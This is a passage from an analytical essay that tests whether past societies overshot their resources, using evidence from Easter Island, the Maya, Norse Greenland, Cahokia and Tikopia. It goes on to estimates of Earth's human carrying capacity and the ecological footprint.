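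The model's fit also depends on the date of settlement. Most archaeologists now think that people arrived in about 1200, although Marshall notes that some argue for occasional visits from about 800. Starting the same equations in 1200 instead of 400 gives roughly 3,500 people in 1722, close to the European estimates. But in this run the population is still growing in 1722, with nearly nine tenths of the stock intact, and does not peak until about 2000. With the later start, the model reproduces the small population the Dutch met without a collapse, but it now badly underestimates how much forest had gone.

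### What happened to the forest

Researchers agree that Easter Island's forest disappeared, but they disagree about how much of the loss was due to people and how much to the Polynesian rats that came with them.

Archaeology Magazine's *Invasive Rats May Have Contributed to Deforestation of Rapa Nui* (2025) reports a study by Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo. Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, once had about 15 million palms. Rats eat palm nuts, and Hunt and Lipo calculated that a single pair could have produced more than 11 million descendants in less than 50 years. They accept that people also cleared land, but think the rats did more of the damage.

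Their calculation shows that there could have been enough rats to eat most of the nuts, not that there were. Rats cannot fell a grown palm, but they could have stopped the forest from regenerating while people burned and cut the standing trees to make room for crops. If so, both contributed to the deforestation, and the evidence does not settle how much each did.

The cause of the deforestation matters for the overshoot argument. A herd strips its range because it is large. If rats did most of the harm on Easter Island, one canoe of settlers could have doomed the forest by bringing them, and we could infer little from its loss about how many people lived there.

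It is also doubtful that losing the palms left people short of food. Marshall quotes Lipo as saying that palms were useless for canoes because they are "big, floppy things", and the island had no large hardwoods. DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, write that there is no evidence that islanders ate much from the palms, and suggest that clearing the forest helped them by opening land for farming. They also cite more recent fieldwork that found no catastrophic erosion, contrary to the old account that the soil washed away once the trees were gone. Gardens soon covered the cleared ground.

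The islanders also kept eating seafood. Jarman, Larsen and colleagues (2017), in *Diet of the prehistoric population of Rapa Nui*, used the chemistry of human remains to study what people had eaten. Work of this kind suggests that 35 to 45 per cent of their diet came from the sea. They may have eaten less fish than the first settlers, but they could still catch it.

The comparison with St. Matthew is therefore weaker than it looks. Lichen was the reindeer's food, but a palm forest is both a resource and an obstacle to farmers. Clearing the palms might have lowered the island's carrying capacity by drying out the soil, or raised it by making space for sweet potatoes.

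### What the radiocarbon dates show

Archaeologists have used counts of radiocarbon dates to estimate the island's population, as they did for Europe's first farmers.

Lima and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, made the strongest recent case for a population decline before 1722. Using 244 dates from 95 sites, they found two declines, one between 1430 and 1550 and the other between 1640 and 1700. They then compared four versions of the logistic equation. In the version that best matched the dates, the carrying capacity fell both when palm cover shrank and when the Pacific climate shifted towards conditions that they associate with drought on the island. Their account therefore differs somewhat from the older one, in which the islanders caused their own collapse.

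DiNapoli and colleagues think that both falls are illusions. Atmospheric radiocarbon changed quickly in the 1400s, which creates a false peak and makes anything after it look like a decline. They add that Lima and colleagues counted one large settlement, Anakena, as about 15 separate sites, and included some 70 dates from ceremonial places, which may reflect religious building more than population size. Their most specific objection is that the fall of 1430 to 1550 lies entirely within a period with more dates than the trend predicts, so what Lima and colleagues call a collapse was a return from an unusual high.

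For their own analysis, DiNapoli and colleagues kept 201 radiocarbon dates, all from homes or places where people had grown or gathered food. They tested the same four explanations: plain logistic growth, and growth that depends on palm cover, climate, or both. For each explanation, they tried 250,000 combinations of parameter values, simulated a set of radiocarbon dates with realistic errors from each combination, and kept the 1,000 combinations whose simulated dates came closest to the real ones.

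Under all four explanations, the population grew steadily from settlement until 1722. The estimated effects of palm cover and climate were close to zero, but with wide margins of error. The real dates fitted all four explanations equally well, and DiNapoli and colleagues admit that their sample may be too small to tell them apart.

They nevertheless write that they have falsified claims of a decline before European contact, which goes too far. If 201 dates cannot show whether losing a whole forest affected the population, they probably cannot rule out a modest decline either. The analysis does remove most of the reason to believe in the two declines that Lima and colleagues reported, and it gives no sign of a large one.

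Other dating studies support this. The archaeologist Mara Mulrooney simulated the settlement dates that a collapse in about 1680 would produce, and the real dates did not match. Christopher Stevenson and several colleagues dated 428 pieces of obsidian (a volcanic glass islanders used for tools) from six parts of the island, and also rejected an island-wide collapse. In 2020 DiNapoli's group dated the building of the stone platforms on which the statues stand, and found that it continued without a break until after European contact. That contradicts the claim that monument building stopped abruptly, although a shrinking population can still build monuments.

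### How many people the gardens could feed

The island can have lost 12,000 of 15,000 people only if it could once feed 15,000, so researchers have tried to estimate how much food the islanders could grow. In 2017 Cedric Puleston and colleagues estimated that sweet potatoes could have supported either about 3,500 people or about 17,500, depending mainly on how much nitrogen the soil supplied, which nobody knows.

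Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, tried to narrow the range by measuring the area of the island's rock gardens. Islanders mixed broken rock into the soil and laid it on top, which kept in moisture, evened out the temperature and released nutrients. Davis and colleagues surveyed rock gardens on foot, used them to train a computer program, and ran it on infrared satellite images of the whole island. The program found 0.76 square kilometres of rock garden. An earlier satellite map had found between 4.9 and 21.1 square kilometres, but its overall accuracy was about 60 per cent, compared with more than 80 per cent for the new one.

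From this they calculated that the gardens could have fed at most 3,901 people. But the calculation contains an error. They multiplied the yields by 760 hectares, and 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares. (A Binghamton University article gives the area as about 180 acres, which is 73 hectares.) The number of people fed is therefore ten times too high:

| Farming | Soil nitrogen | Yield, tonnes per hectare a year | People fed, as published | People fed by 76 hectares |
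|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | Low | 1.46 | 1,119 | 112 |
| Every year | High | 5.09 | 3,901 | 390 |
| 5 years on, 5 off | Low | 2.38 | 912 | 91 |
| 5 years on, 5 off | High | 8.00 | 3,066 | 307 |
| 3 years on, 15 off | Low | 5.61 | 716 | 72 |
| 3 years on, 15 off | High | 17.60 | 2,248 | 225 |

Davis and colleagues averaged the published figures to get about 2,000 people, then added 50% for seafood and other crops to reach 3,000, the number Europeans reported. With the correct area, the same steps give about 300.

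A population of about 300 cannot be right, because the Dutch met many more people than that. Either the islanders grew most of their food outside the mapped gardens, or the map misses most of the gardens. The Binghamton article mentions that early European visitors thought gardens covered a tenth of the island, which would be about 16 square kilometres. Stevenson, who worked on the earlier map, argues in Science News' *A new study challenges the idea* that the new map badly underestimates the gardens. Davis and colleagues accept that modern building and ploughing have destroyed some gardens, and that the remaining ones may not all have been in use at the same time.

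The map probably still shows the surviving rock gardens more accurately than the old map. But it cannot be used to set an upper limit on the population, and it is no longer evidence against a peak of 15,000.

### Fifteen genomes

The best evidence against a large collapse comes from DNA. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains travellers had taken to a museum in Paris. The islanders had no European ancestry and were almost certainly born before the 1860s, when slave raids and smallpox destroyed most of the population.

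People in a small population tend to share recent ancestors, so many of them carry the same combinations of genetic variants. Each generation breaks up some of these combinations, so the pattern that remains shows roughly when the population was small. The 15 genomes show that the islanders' population was smallest about 28 generations, or 800 years, before these people were born, around the time of settlement, and then grew steadily.

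A curve like this can fail to show a brief fall in population, so Moreno-Mayar and colleagues simulated populations with known histories. Each simulated population shrank once when the settlers arrived and could shrink again later. The researchers varied the date and size of both falls, and the growth rate after them. They then estimated each population's history from its simulated DNA, as they had for the real islanders, and compared the results.

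The simulations with no second population fall matched the real genomes best. Those in which only 10 to 50 per cent of people survived a second fall did not match, and the probability of so clear a difference arising by chance was less than one in 100,000. The method does not reliably estimate population size, so the researchers relied on the shape of the population curve.

This rules out the usual story, in which the population fell to 3,000 from 15,000 (leaving 20 per cent) or from 10,000 (leaving 30 per cent). But the genome data were not enough to tell a drop from 5,000 to 3,000, which would have left 60 per cent, from no drop at all. A second test, which used long stretches of DNA that a person had inherited in identical form from both parents, could exclude only falls that left 20 per cent or less of the population.

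Losing two people in five would have been terrible. Nobody has good evidence that this happened, but the DNA is compatible with a moderate decline of this size, which Lima and colleagues might believe occurred.

The genomes also fitted best with population growth of less than 0.3 per cent a year, about a third of the initial rate in Brander and Taylor's model. A population growing that slowly would have had much more time to notice a shortage.

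### Drought

Drought could have reduced the population even without deforestation. Gaps in the sediment of one of the island's crater lakes suggest that it dried out between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries. The ecologist Valentí Rull argues that such droughts disrupted society, ended monument building and drove people from the coast towards another crater lake.

Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* discusses a 2025 study of the island's sediments. The researchers say that a long drought began in the sixteenth century and must have made life harder, but they see no strong evidence that the population collapsed before 1722. They treat the drought as background to social change and do not claim that it caused any particular change. DiNapoli and colleagues add that islanders could drink groundwater that seeps out along the coast, where most of the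 dated settlements are and where activity did not drop.

If the population did fall in these centuries, the effects of drought will be hard to separate from those of deforestation, because both happened at the same time. Soil on a treeless island also holds less water, so the drought may have done more damage than it would have on a forested one.

### The dieback that certainly happened

According to Brander and Taylor, about 3,000 people lived on Easter Island in 1862, the same number as in 1722. In 1862 and 1863, slave traders from Peru carried off about a third of them. Many of the captives died of smallpox, and the few who came home brought the disease with them. By 1877 the island had 111 inhabitants, 96 per cent fewer than in 1862.

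Easter Island's forest was gone long before its population fell to a tiny remnant, and the islanders had kept up their numbers without trees for at least 140 years. But the ruined statues and the few survivors impressed later visitors, and they make a story of self-destruction easy to believe.

### Applying the four tests

The first test is whether the population was large relative to the yearly food yield. This is unknown, because estimates of how many people the island could feed range from 3,500 to 17,500, and the one attempt to narrow that range by measuring gardens was flawed. The genomes make a fall of more than half unlikely, so if the population fell to 3,000, its peak was probably not far above 6,000.

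Pollen shows that Easter Island's palms were drawn down, but rats may have done much of the damage, and the islanders may not have relied on the palms for food. They did depend on the soil, for which there is no comparable measurement.

The case fails the test of deaths, because no study has convincingly shown that the population fell before 1722. If it did fall, some of the missing people might have sailed away. About a tenth of the 15 islanders' DNA came from Native Americans, through contact that Moreno-Mayar and colleagues date to between 1250 and 1430. Bassi (2026) reports in *Native Hawaiians Descend From a Group of 'Ultravoyagers'* on a study of more than 1,000 living Polynesians suggesting that early voyagers sailed from Easter Island to Hawaii. The island was probably cut off by the time its last large timber was gone, but it had earlier been less isolated than Diamond's comparison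 with the Earth requires.

There is no clear evidence of a population collapse on Easter Island that deforestation could have caused. The only documented dieback came from slavery and imported disease, so the island fails as an example of collapse caused by overshoot.

Easter Island therefore does not support premise 2, that human societies have overshot and died back, although a moderate decline remains possible. It does show that people can lose an entire forest over a few centuries without stopping the loss, which counts against relying on foresight. The islanders were protected because their food did not depend on the forest. A society lacks that protection if its harvests depend on the stock it is burning, as Catton said of modern farming and its fuel.

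## Other societies said to have outgrown their resources

Premise 2, that human societies have overshot and died back, rests on more than Easter Island. Diamond's *Collapse* also covers the Maya of Central America and the Norse of Greenland, and archaeologists have given a similar account of Cahokia, a Native American city on the Mississippi. Diamond's examples of success include Tikopia, a Pacific island whose people ran down some of their resources and then changed how they lived.

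### The Classic Maya

Between about 800 and 1000, most of the Maya cities in the south and centre of the Yucatán peninsula lost their rulers and then nearly all their people. The Maya are the most likely of these societies to have overshot their resources, because the lowlands were so crowded beforehand.

Forest hid how crowded the Maya lowlands had been until archaeologists began mapping from aircraft with lidar, a laser that measures the ground through gaps in the leaves. Canuto, Estrada-Belli and colleagues (2018), in *Ancient lowland Maya complexity as revealed by airborne laser scanning*, mapped 2,144 square kilometres of northern Guatemala and found 61,480 structures. After allowing for buildings that were not homes or that stood empty, they estimated 80 to 120 people per square kilometre between 650 and 800, or 7 to 11 million across the central lowlands. In 2025 archaeologists using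 more surveys raised the figure to between 9.5 and 16 million, according to Tulane University's *Ancient Maya population may have topped 16 million*. For comparison, England in 1300 had at most about 6 million people on a larger area.

Canuto and colleagues also compared the population of each area they surveyed with the farmland there, assuming that each person needed 0.48 hectares:

| Area | People, 650–800 | People its own land could feed | Share of capacity |
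|---|---|---|---|
| Naachtun | 37,889 | 17,062 | 222% |
| Tikal | 38,892 | 22,298 | 174% |
| Xultun | 17,438 | 10,008 | 174% |
| El Perú | 12,956 | 8,777 | 148% |
| Eight other areas | 87,285 | 184,894 | 47% |
| Whole survey | 194,460 | 243,039 | 80% |

Four of the surveyed Maya areas had far more people than their own land could feed, but the surveyed region as a whole had land to spare. Food from the countryside could have fed the cities, although porters would have had to carry it because the Maya had no draught animals.

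The total of 80 per cent could be too low or too high. The 2025 population estimate is about 45 per cent higher than the earlier one, and if the surveyed areas had 45 per cent more people on the same fields, they would be at 116 per cent of capacity. But the calculation also assumes that a hectare of terraces or drained wetland fed no more people than a hectare that farmers cleared, burned and later left fallow, and the Maya presumably built terraces because they yielded more. The lowlands were probably close to their carrying capacity (K), but the figures can't show whether they were above it.

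The Maya damaged their land, though the worst damage came early. In 2007 Flavio Anselmetti and colleagues measured the soil that had washed into Lake Salpetén in Guatemala and found that erosion was fastest before about 250, centuries before the population peaked. Clean water was also running short in at least one city. *Molecular genetic and geochemical assays reveal severe contamination of drinking water reservoirs* (2020) reports high levels of mercury, and of cyanobacteria that make deadly toxins, in two of Tikal's largest reservoirs.

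The evidence for drought comes from lakes and caves. When Lake Chichancanab in northern Yucatán shrank, gypsum settled on its bed. In 2018 Nicholas Evans and colleagues analysed water trapped in the gypsum and estimated that rainfall had dropped by about half. Lake mud is hard to date closely, but some stalagmites add a visible layer every year. For *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico* (2025), James, Carolin and colleagues took about 12 samples from each layer of one stalagmite. The oxygen in the rock is heavier in dry years than in wet ones, and the many samples let them distinguish each summer's rains, on which maize depends. Between 871 and 1021 they found eight droughts in which the summer rains were poor for at least three years in a row. The longest lasted 13 years, from about 929 to 942. No drought in the region's written records from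 1500 to 1900 lasted more than ten years.

Cities in the same region fared differently. At Uxmal the last dated inscription is from 907, after a run of droughts, and its political system probably ended in about 950. Chichén Itzá flourished into the late 900s, perhaps because it could draw on tribute and trade for maize, and declined only after about 1025. Some northern states had risen while the wetter south was emptying, so dry weather alone can't explain which places lost their people. The stalagmite is also weak evidence about the southern cities, because its record begins in 871, when they were already declining, and it grew at the other end of the peninsula.

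Drought might have killed many Maya even if they had never overused their land. James and colleagues cite estimates that colonial Yucatán lost between 20 and 50 per cent of its Maya population in famines after failed maize harvests, with the worst losses around 1650. Far fewer people lived there then than in 800, though they also had to pay tribute to the Spanish. But the Maya may have made their own droughts worse by clearing the forest. In 2012 Benjamin Cook and colleagues used a climate model to estimate that this had cut the region's rainfall by 5 to 15 per cent.

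Nobody knows how many people died and how many left. Turner and Sabloff (2012), in *Classic Period collapse of the Central Maya Lowlands*, argue that damaged land, a drying climate and a shift in trade from overland routes to the sea led people to move elsewhere in the peninsula. Sánchez-Morales, Beach and colleagues (2026), in *Maya Postclassic persistence in the Birds of Paradise Wetland Fields, Belize*, found that farmers in northern Belize kept using wetland fields until perhaps 1400, within a kilometre of uplands that had emptied. The village excavated there dates from the eleventh century onwards, and its founders may well have been families who had left those uplands.

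A slow decline would leave little trace of mass death. A population that falls by 90 per cent over 150 years shrinks by only about 1.5 per cent a year, which slightly more deaths, fewer births and steady emigration could cause. But the northern cities and the coast show no growth of several million people, so deaths probably exceeded births for generations.

The Maya therefore probably pass the tests of size and deaths. They pass the drawdown test only in part, because the timing of the soil loss does not fit simple exhaustion. The causal test is the hardest to apply, because drought, war and lost trade all came at about the same time.

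### The Norse in Greenland

Norse settlers reached Greenland from Iceland in about 985 and built two clusters of farms, the Western and Eastern Settlements. They kept cattle, sheep and goats and hunted seals. At their peak they numbered perhaps little more than 2,000. The Western Settlement was empty by about 1400, and the Eastern Settlement by about 1450.

Diamond argued that the Greenland Norse had ruined their pastures by clearing trees, cutting turf and grazing too many animals. They did cause erosion, but it was modest. In 2012 Charly Massa and colleagues measured it from the mud of Lake Igaliku, in the Eastern Settlement. By 1180 the land was losing about 8 millimetres of soil a century, twice the natural rate. After 1335 the vegetation began to recover and erosion slowed, a century before the last farmers disappeared. Modern sheep farming on the same land has caused losses of up to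 21 millimetres a century.

The climate harmed the farms in ways that the Norse could not have prevented. Boyang Zhao and colleagues (2022) studied another lake near the Eastern Settlement and found little change in temperature but a long drying trend. Dry summers meant less of the hay that cattle lived on all winter. The sea also rose. Marisa Borreggine and colleagues (2023) calculated that the growing ice sheet pushed down the land and attracted seawater, raising the local sea level by up to 3.3 metres while the Norse lived there and flooding low-lying ground near many farms.

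Of Norse Greenland's resources, walruses show the clearest signs of depletion. The Norse paid for European iron and timber with walrus ivory, and in 2020 James Barrett and colleagues examined the pieces of skull shipped with the tusks. Over time these came from smaller animals, more of them female, and from further north, which suggests that hunters had depleted the nearer herds. Elephant ivory was also competing with walrus ivory in Europe, and the Black Death had killed perhaps half the people of Norway, Greenland's main trading partner. A shortage of walruses could have cut the settlers off from iron, but they did not depend on walruses for food.

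Some of the Greenland Norse may have starved. At one farm in the Western Settlement, the last layer of rubbish contained the bones of butchered hunting dogs, which people would hardly have eaten except in desperation. But the latest graves in the Eastern Settlement look orderly, and archaeologists have found few valuables on the farms, as one would expect if the owners had taken them when they left. Plague struck Iceland in 1402 and left farms vacant, so young Greenlanders had somewhere to go. Losing ten young adults a year could have ended a settlement of 2,000 within a few generations.

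Two comparisons weigh against overshoot as the main cause. Icelanders destroyed most of their woodland and lost far more soil than the Norse Greenlanders did, yet Iceland remained inhabited. The Inuit, who had spread south along the same coast, survived the same centuries by hunting ringed seals and whales. The Greenland case only weakly meets the test of drawdown and probably fails the causal test, while the tests of size and deaths remain open.

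### Cahokia

Cahokia, across the river from present-day St. Louis, was the largest settlement north of Mexico before Columbus. About 15,000 people lived at its centre around 1100. The region was losing people by about 1200, and nobody lived at the site by 1400.

In 1993 Neal Lopinot and William Woods suggested that the Cahokians had caused Cahokia's decline by cutting wood. With fewer trees to hold the soil on the hills, rain would have washed more of it into the creeks, which would have flooded more often and less predictably. Farmers on the fertile floodplain would then have lost crops and moved to the hills, making the erosion worse. Lopinot and Woods said they did not have enough data to call this a probable explanation, but other writers cited it for decades.

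Floods leave layers of sand and silt, so the idea is easy to test. Rankin, Barrier and Horsley (2021), in *Evaluating narratives of ecocide with the stratigraphic record at Cahokia Mounds*, dug beside two mounds in the lowest part of the city centre and drilled 43 cores nearby. Next to one mound they found the dark topsoil on which the Cahokians had walked. Its top 10 centimetres contained waste from burning coal, so this soil was still the surface when the first local mine opened in 1853. The flood deposits lay above it and also contained coal waste. About 1.5 metres of sediment had covered the area by 1921, when engineers diverted the creeks into canals.

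The creeks did flood more often, but some 450 years after the Cahokians had left. Rankin and colleagues excavated only a small area, although an earlier survey had found the same buried surface elsewhere on the floodplain. Their excavation can't show whether people ran short of timber, but pollen from a nearby lake makes a severe shortage unlikely. Trees became scarcer before the city grew, stayed at about that level while people lived there, and increased after they had left.

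The evidence therefore does not support the claim that overuse of resources caused Cahokia's decline through flooding, and the pollen is evidence against resource depletion. Nobody has shown that the city had more people than its harvests could feed or that most of its people died there. The wider region had also lost much of its population by 1500, which local woodcutting cannot explain.

### Tikopia, where people held their numbers down

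Tikopia, a remote island in the Solomon Islands, covers less than five square kilometres. When the anthropologist Raymond Firth lived there in 1928 and 1929, it had nearly 1,300 people, or more than 250 per square kilometre. Polynesians and earlier settlers had been farming it for almost 3,000 years.

The people of Tikopia began much as the settlers of other Pacific islands did. Patrick Kirch and Douglas Yen excavated there in the 1970s and found that the first settlers had burned forest to make gardens and had sharply reduced the island's birds and shellfish. Later layers contain less charcoal. By then people had turned most of the island into orchards, with nut and fruit trees growing above yams and other root crops. Many of these trees bear fruit within a few years, so the people who planted them could expect to eat from them, unlike anyone who planted a palm on Easter Island.

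The islanders also gave up pigs, whose bones disappear from the record in about 1600. According to their traditions, they killed the pigs because the animals were rooting up gardens. Pigs also eat food that people could eat, and Diamond estimated that it takes about ten pounds of vegetables to produce one pound of pork. In the formula K = Y/c, giving up pigs raised the island's carrying capacity, K, by lowering consumption per person, c.

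The Tikopians also limited births. Chiefs urged families to stay small, and many younger sons never married. Couples used withdrawal and sometimes abortion. Parents killed some newborns, and young men set out on sea voyages from which few returned. According to tradition, one group also drove another off the island in a fight over land. Tikopia avoided a dieback, but by harsh means.

Missionaries and colonial officials discouraged several of the customs that had limited the population, and by 1952 it had reached about 1,750. A cyclone destroyed most of the crops that year, and the islanders went hungry. The colonial government shipped in food, which kept deaths low, and many islanders later moved elsewhere. The chiefs then set a limit of 1,115 residents.

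Tikopia meets the tests of size and, for its birds and shellfish, drawdown. No large dieback is known to have followed, though an early one could have gone unrecorded because nobody counted the islanders before modern times. The case is evidence against any rule that people who draw down their resources must crash. It may not be a good guide to larger societies, because people can walk across the island in an hour, so everyone can see the gardens and knows who has too many children.

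### Cases chosen for how they ended

Studying only societies that collapsed cannot show how often heavy use of resources leads to collapse. Suppose 100 societies use their land heavily and 100 use it lightly, and ten of the first group and five of the second collapse. A historian who studies only the 15 collapses will find heavy use in two thirds of them, and might conclude that it usually leads to collapse, even though 90 of the 100 heavy users did not collapse. Half of the ten that did might have collapsed anyway.

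Archaeology makes this problem worse because an empty city attracts more attention than a village whose people changed their crops and stayed. Researchers also look harder for environmental damage where they know something went wrong. Diamond partly avoided the problem by including successes such as Tikopia and Tokugawa Japan, but he chose cases for the lessons they offered, so they can't be used to estimate how often societies collapse.

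*Bucking the trend* (Plunkett and Swindles, 2022) reconstructs a thousand years of land use at a remote upland site in the north of Ireland. People kept living and farming there through the climate swings of the period, although one might expect them to abandon such a marginal place. One site can't show how common this was, and the study concerns climate more than overuse of resources.

In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) looked for a general pattern across 16 regions on six continents over 30,000 years. They collected radiocarbon dates from earlier studies and used the number of dates as a measure of population, as archaeologists have for Europe's first farmers. For each region they fitted a curve of steady growth, and they counted a downturn wherever the number of dates fell well below that curve for more than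 ten years.

The study found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. In about a third of them, activity fell by more than half. Most ended before activity had fully recovered, but in 40 per cent it had regained at least nine tenths of its earlier level. The original studies gave no clear cause for 65 of the downturns and attributed 48 to the environment alone, most often to drought. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than other people.

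Riris and colleagues mainly found that where downturns were more frequent, populations lost less in each one and recovered better. They suggest that people who live through repeated crises learn how to cope and pass the knowledge on. But the way they measured frequency may have produced part of this result. They divided each downturn's place in its region's sequence by the downturn's length, so a region's fifth downturn scores 100 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, and only 10 if it lasted 500. Short downturns have less time to become deep, so they would tend to combine a high "frequency" with small losses even if nobody had learned anything.

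The study is better evidence on how deep and long past downturns were. Most were slow and partial, unlike the crash on St. Matthew. The study only partly solves the selection problem, because Riris and colleagues left out regions where earlier researchers had found no downturns. They also did not test whether people had been depleting their resources, so the study can't show how often doing so leads to a downturn.

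### The dispute over *Questioning Collapse*

The best-known reply to Diamond is *Questioning Collapse* (2010), a book of essays edited by the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee. Its contributors, mostly archaeologists, historians and anthropologists, objected to the word "collapse". Millions of people speak Mayan languages today, so they thought it misleading to write as if the Maya had vanished. They also objected to Diamond's subtitle, *How Societies Choose to Fail or Succeed*, which they thought blamed people for disasters that conquest and colonial rule had caused.

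Diamond answered in a review in *Nature* the same year. He thought it made no sense to call a society resilient when most of its people had disappeared, or when it had lost its writing and government for centuries.

Diamond is right about the Maya. The existence of modern Maya doesn't rule out a dieback, because a population can fall by 90 per cent and still have millions of descendants a thousand years later. What happened to the southern cities meets any reasonable definition of societal collapse. On Easter Island his critics are right, since the only certain dieback there was caused by slave raids and smallpox. The archaeologist Joel Berglund argued in the book that the Norse left Greenland in an orderly way, which fits the Eastern Settlement better than the Western.

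The critics' most important objection is that writers often know people cut trees or grazed animals and assume, without checking, that ruin followed. Cahokia is a clear example, though Rankin and colleagues accept that newer data support self-inflicted damage in some other cases. National Geographic describes resource depletion as a dominant explanation, over the last half century, for why past societies failed, so readers can easily accept an untested claim of this kind as fact.

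Diamond also claimed less than people who cite him often think. He listed five factors in collapse, including climate change, hostile neighbours and the loss of trading partners, and wrote that he knew of no collapse due to environmental damage alone. He therefore doesn't assert premise 2 in the form that the argument about humanity requires.

### What remains of premise 2

Premise 2 is unproven, and the Maya are the main reason not to call it false. They were numerous enough to be near or above the land's carrying capacity, they had damaged that land, and most of them disappeared from the most crowded areas. It is reasonable to think that the Maya overshot, but no one can show that they would have survived the droughts with fewer people or better soil.

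The evidence supports a weaker claim, that crowding and depletion can leave a society less able to withstand a shock. It also suggests that human declines usually take generations. This gives people time to respond, but it can also make the problem harder to notice, since a loss of 1 or 2 per cent a year may not seem like a crisis at the time.

These cases are less reassuring about the future than they seem, because people could emigrate. Some of the Maya could move to the wetlands or the north, and the Norse could sail to Iceland. Many of those who left probably survived, which is one reason the cases provide such weak evidence of mass deaths. If humanity as a whole exceeded what the Earth can support, people could move between countries but not to a less crowded planet.

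## Whether humanity already exceeds Earth's carrying capacity

Premise 3, that humanity now exceeds Earth's carrying capacity (K), is hard to check because researchers have never agreed on K for humans. Their estimates differ more than a thousandfold. The current population is much better known, at about 8.3 billion, and that count is probably right to within a few per cent.

### Why the estimates disagree

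In 1679 the Dutch microscope maker Antoni van Leeuwenhoek estimated that the Earth could support 13.4 billion people. His was the earliest of 66 estimates that the American biologist Joel Cohen collected for a 1995 book. Those from the second half of the twentieth century range from less than 1 billion people to more than 1,000 billion, and Cohen left one off his chart because it was above 10 million billion. Half of the others lie between 4 and 16 billion.

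In *Can Earth support 4 billion people sustainably and well?* (2024), Cohen looked back on his survey of carrying capacity estimates and noted that they had spread further apart, whereas estimates of a physical quantity usually converge as methods improve. He thought some were more political than scientific, and that people published high figures to show that population growth was harmless and low ones to show that there were already too many people. In 2004 the economists Jeroen van den Bergh and Piet Rietveld reviewed 94 estimates and got a median of 7.7 billion, which the world's population passed in about 2019. That median can't settle whether humanity has exceeded Earth's carrying capacity, because the estimates rest on different assumptions about how people will live.

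Earth's carrying capacity depends heavily on diet. The world harvests roughly 3 billion tonnes of grain a year. People who eat mostly grain need about 200 kilograms each, so the harvest could feed 15 billion of them. Americans use about 800 kilograms each, mostly as animal feed, so the same harvest could feed fewer than 4 billion people on their diet. The two estimates use the same yield, Y, in the formula K = Y/c and differ only in consumption per person, c.

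Cohen lists 11 questions that anyone estimating K has to answer. Some concern living standards, inequality and technology, and others concern time and risk. For example, the world has plenty of oil for the next five years but, with current technology, probably not for the next 500. If the Earth could support only 1 billion people through an ice age, then its capacity over the next 100,000 years is 1 billion, even if more can live in the present warm period. Similarly, Hirta can support more sheep if we ignore rough winters.

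Nobody can say how many people the Earth could support under all possible arrangements, but it is reasonable to ask whether 8.3 billion people could go on living as they do now with current technology. Cohen's conclusion that human carrying capacity has "questionable scientific content" is therefore too harsh if it applies to every use of the idea.

### The ecological footprint and Earth Overshoot Day

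William Rees and his student Mathis Wackernagel devised the ecological footprint in the 1990s to answer whether humanity exceeds Earth's carrying capacity. The footprint is the area of productive land and sea that people need to supply what they take from nature and to absorb their waste. Biocapacity is the area available. Both are measured in global hectares, which are hectares of world-average productivity, so a hectare of rich cropland counts for more than a hectare of poor pasture.

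Global Footprint Network's *About Earth Overshoot Day* gives the formula for the date on which humanity has used as much as the Earth regenerates in the whole year:

(biocapacity ÷ footprint) × 365

The Global Footprint Network, which Wackernagel co-founded, put humanity's ecological footprint for 2026 at 1.73 times Earth's biocapacity. At that rate, people would use a full year's biocapacity in 211 days (365 divided by 1.73), or by July 30.

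Earth Overshoot Day fell six days later in 2026 than in 2025, when it was July 24, but only because an estimate had been revised. According to *Estimating the Date of Earth Overshoot Day 2026* (Lin and Wackernagel, 2026), climate scientists had raised their estimate of how much carbon dioxide the oceans absorb, which moved the date eight days later. The footprint had also grown by about 0.5 per cent and biocapacity had shrunk by 0.4 per cent, which together moved the date two days earlier, a quarter as far.

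Global Footprint Network also calculates an overshoot date for each country, assuming that everyone in the world lived as its residents do. *Humanity Has Already Used Up Earth's Natural Resources for 2026* (2026), an article by the news site Earth.Org, lists several of these dates. Dividing 365 by the day of the year on which a country's date falls gives the number of Earths needed if everyone lived that way, and dividing 8.3 billion by that number gives the population one Earth could support.

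| If everyone lived like people in | Overshoot day, 2026 | Earths needed | People one Earth could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | February 4 | 10.4 | 0.8 billion |
| United States | March 14 | 5.0 | 1.7 billion |
| China | May 27 | 2.5 | 3.3 billion |
| The average country | July 30 | 1.73 | 4.8 billion |
| Honduras | November 27 | 1.1 | 7.5 billion |

Countries whose people use less than an equal share of the Earth's biocapacity, such as India, have no overshoot day. If everyone lived as people there do, the present population would stay within that biocapacity, though most people would not choose to be that poor.

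### An excess made of carbon

The footprint has six components: cropland, grazing land, fishing grounds, forest for timber, built-up land, and the forest that would be needed to absorb carbon dioxide. Blomqvist, Brook and colleagues (2013), in *Does the Shoe Fit?*, pointed out that all of the global excess comes from carbon. None of the other five components shows an overshoot.

Ecological footprint accounts calculate both the footprint and the biocapacity of cropland from the same harvests, so for the world as a whole the two must balance. A bumper crop grown while the soil washes away adds equally to both. The accounts therefore can't detect the kind of depletion that ruined the reindeer's range, and in this respect they may make humanity's position look better than it is.

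The carbon component has the opposite weakness. The accountants subtract what the oceans absorb from the year's emissions, then work out how many hectares of hypothetical average forest would be needed to take up the rest. Carbon makes up about 60 per cent of the total footprint, or a little over 1 Earth out of the 1.73, and everything else comes to about 0.7. If the accountants assumed trees that absorbed three to four times as much carbon per hectare, the calculated overshoot would disappear with no change in human activity. Blomqvist and colleagues made this point in a second article, *The Ecological Footprint Remains a Misleading Metric of Global Sustainability*, and thought the measure too misleading for serious use in science or policy.

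Rees and Wackernagel (2013), in *The Shoe Fits, but the Footprint is Larger than Earth*, replied that the method estimates human demand on ecosystems, which includes absorbing carbon waste as well as growing food. They are right to count carbon. Whatever kind of forest the method assumes, people emit more carbon dioxide than land and sea absorb, and the rest stays in the air and warms the planet.

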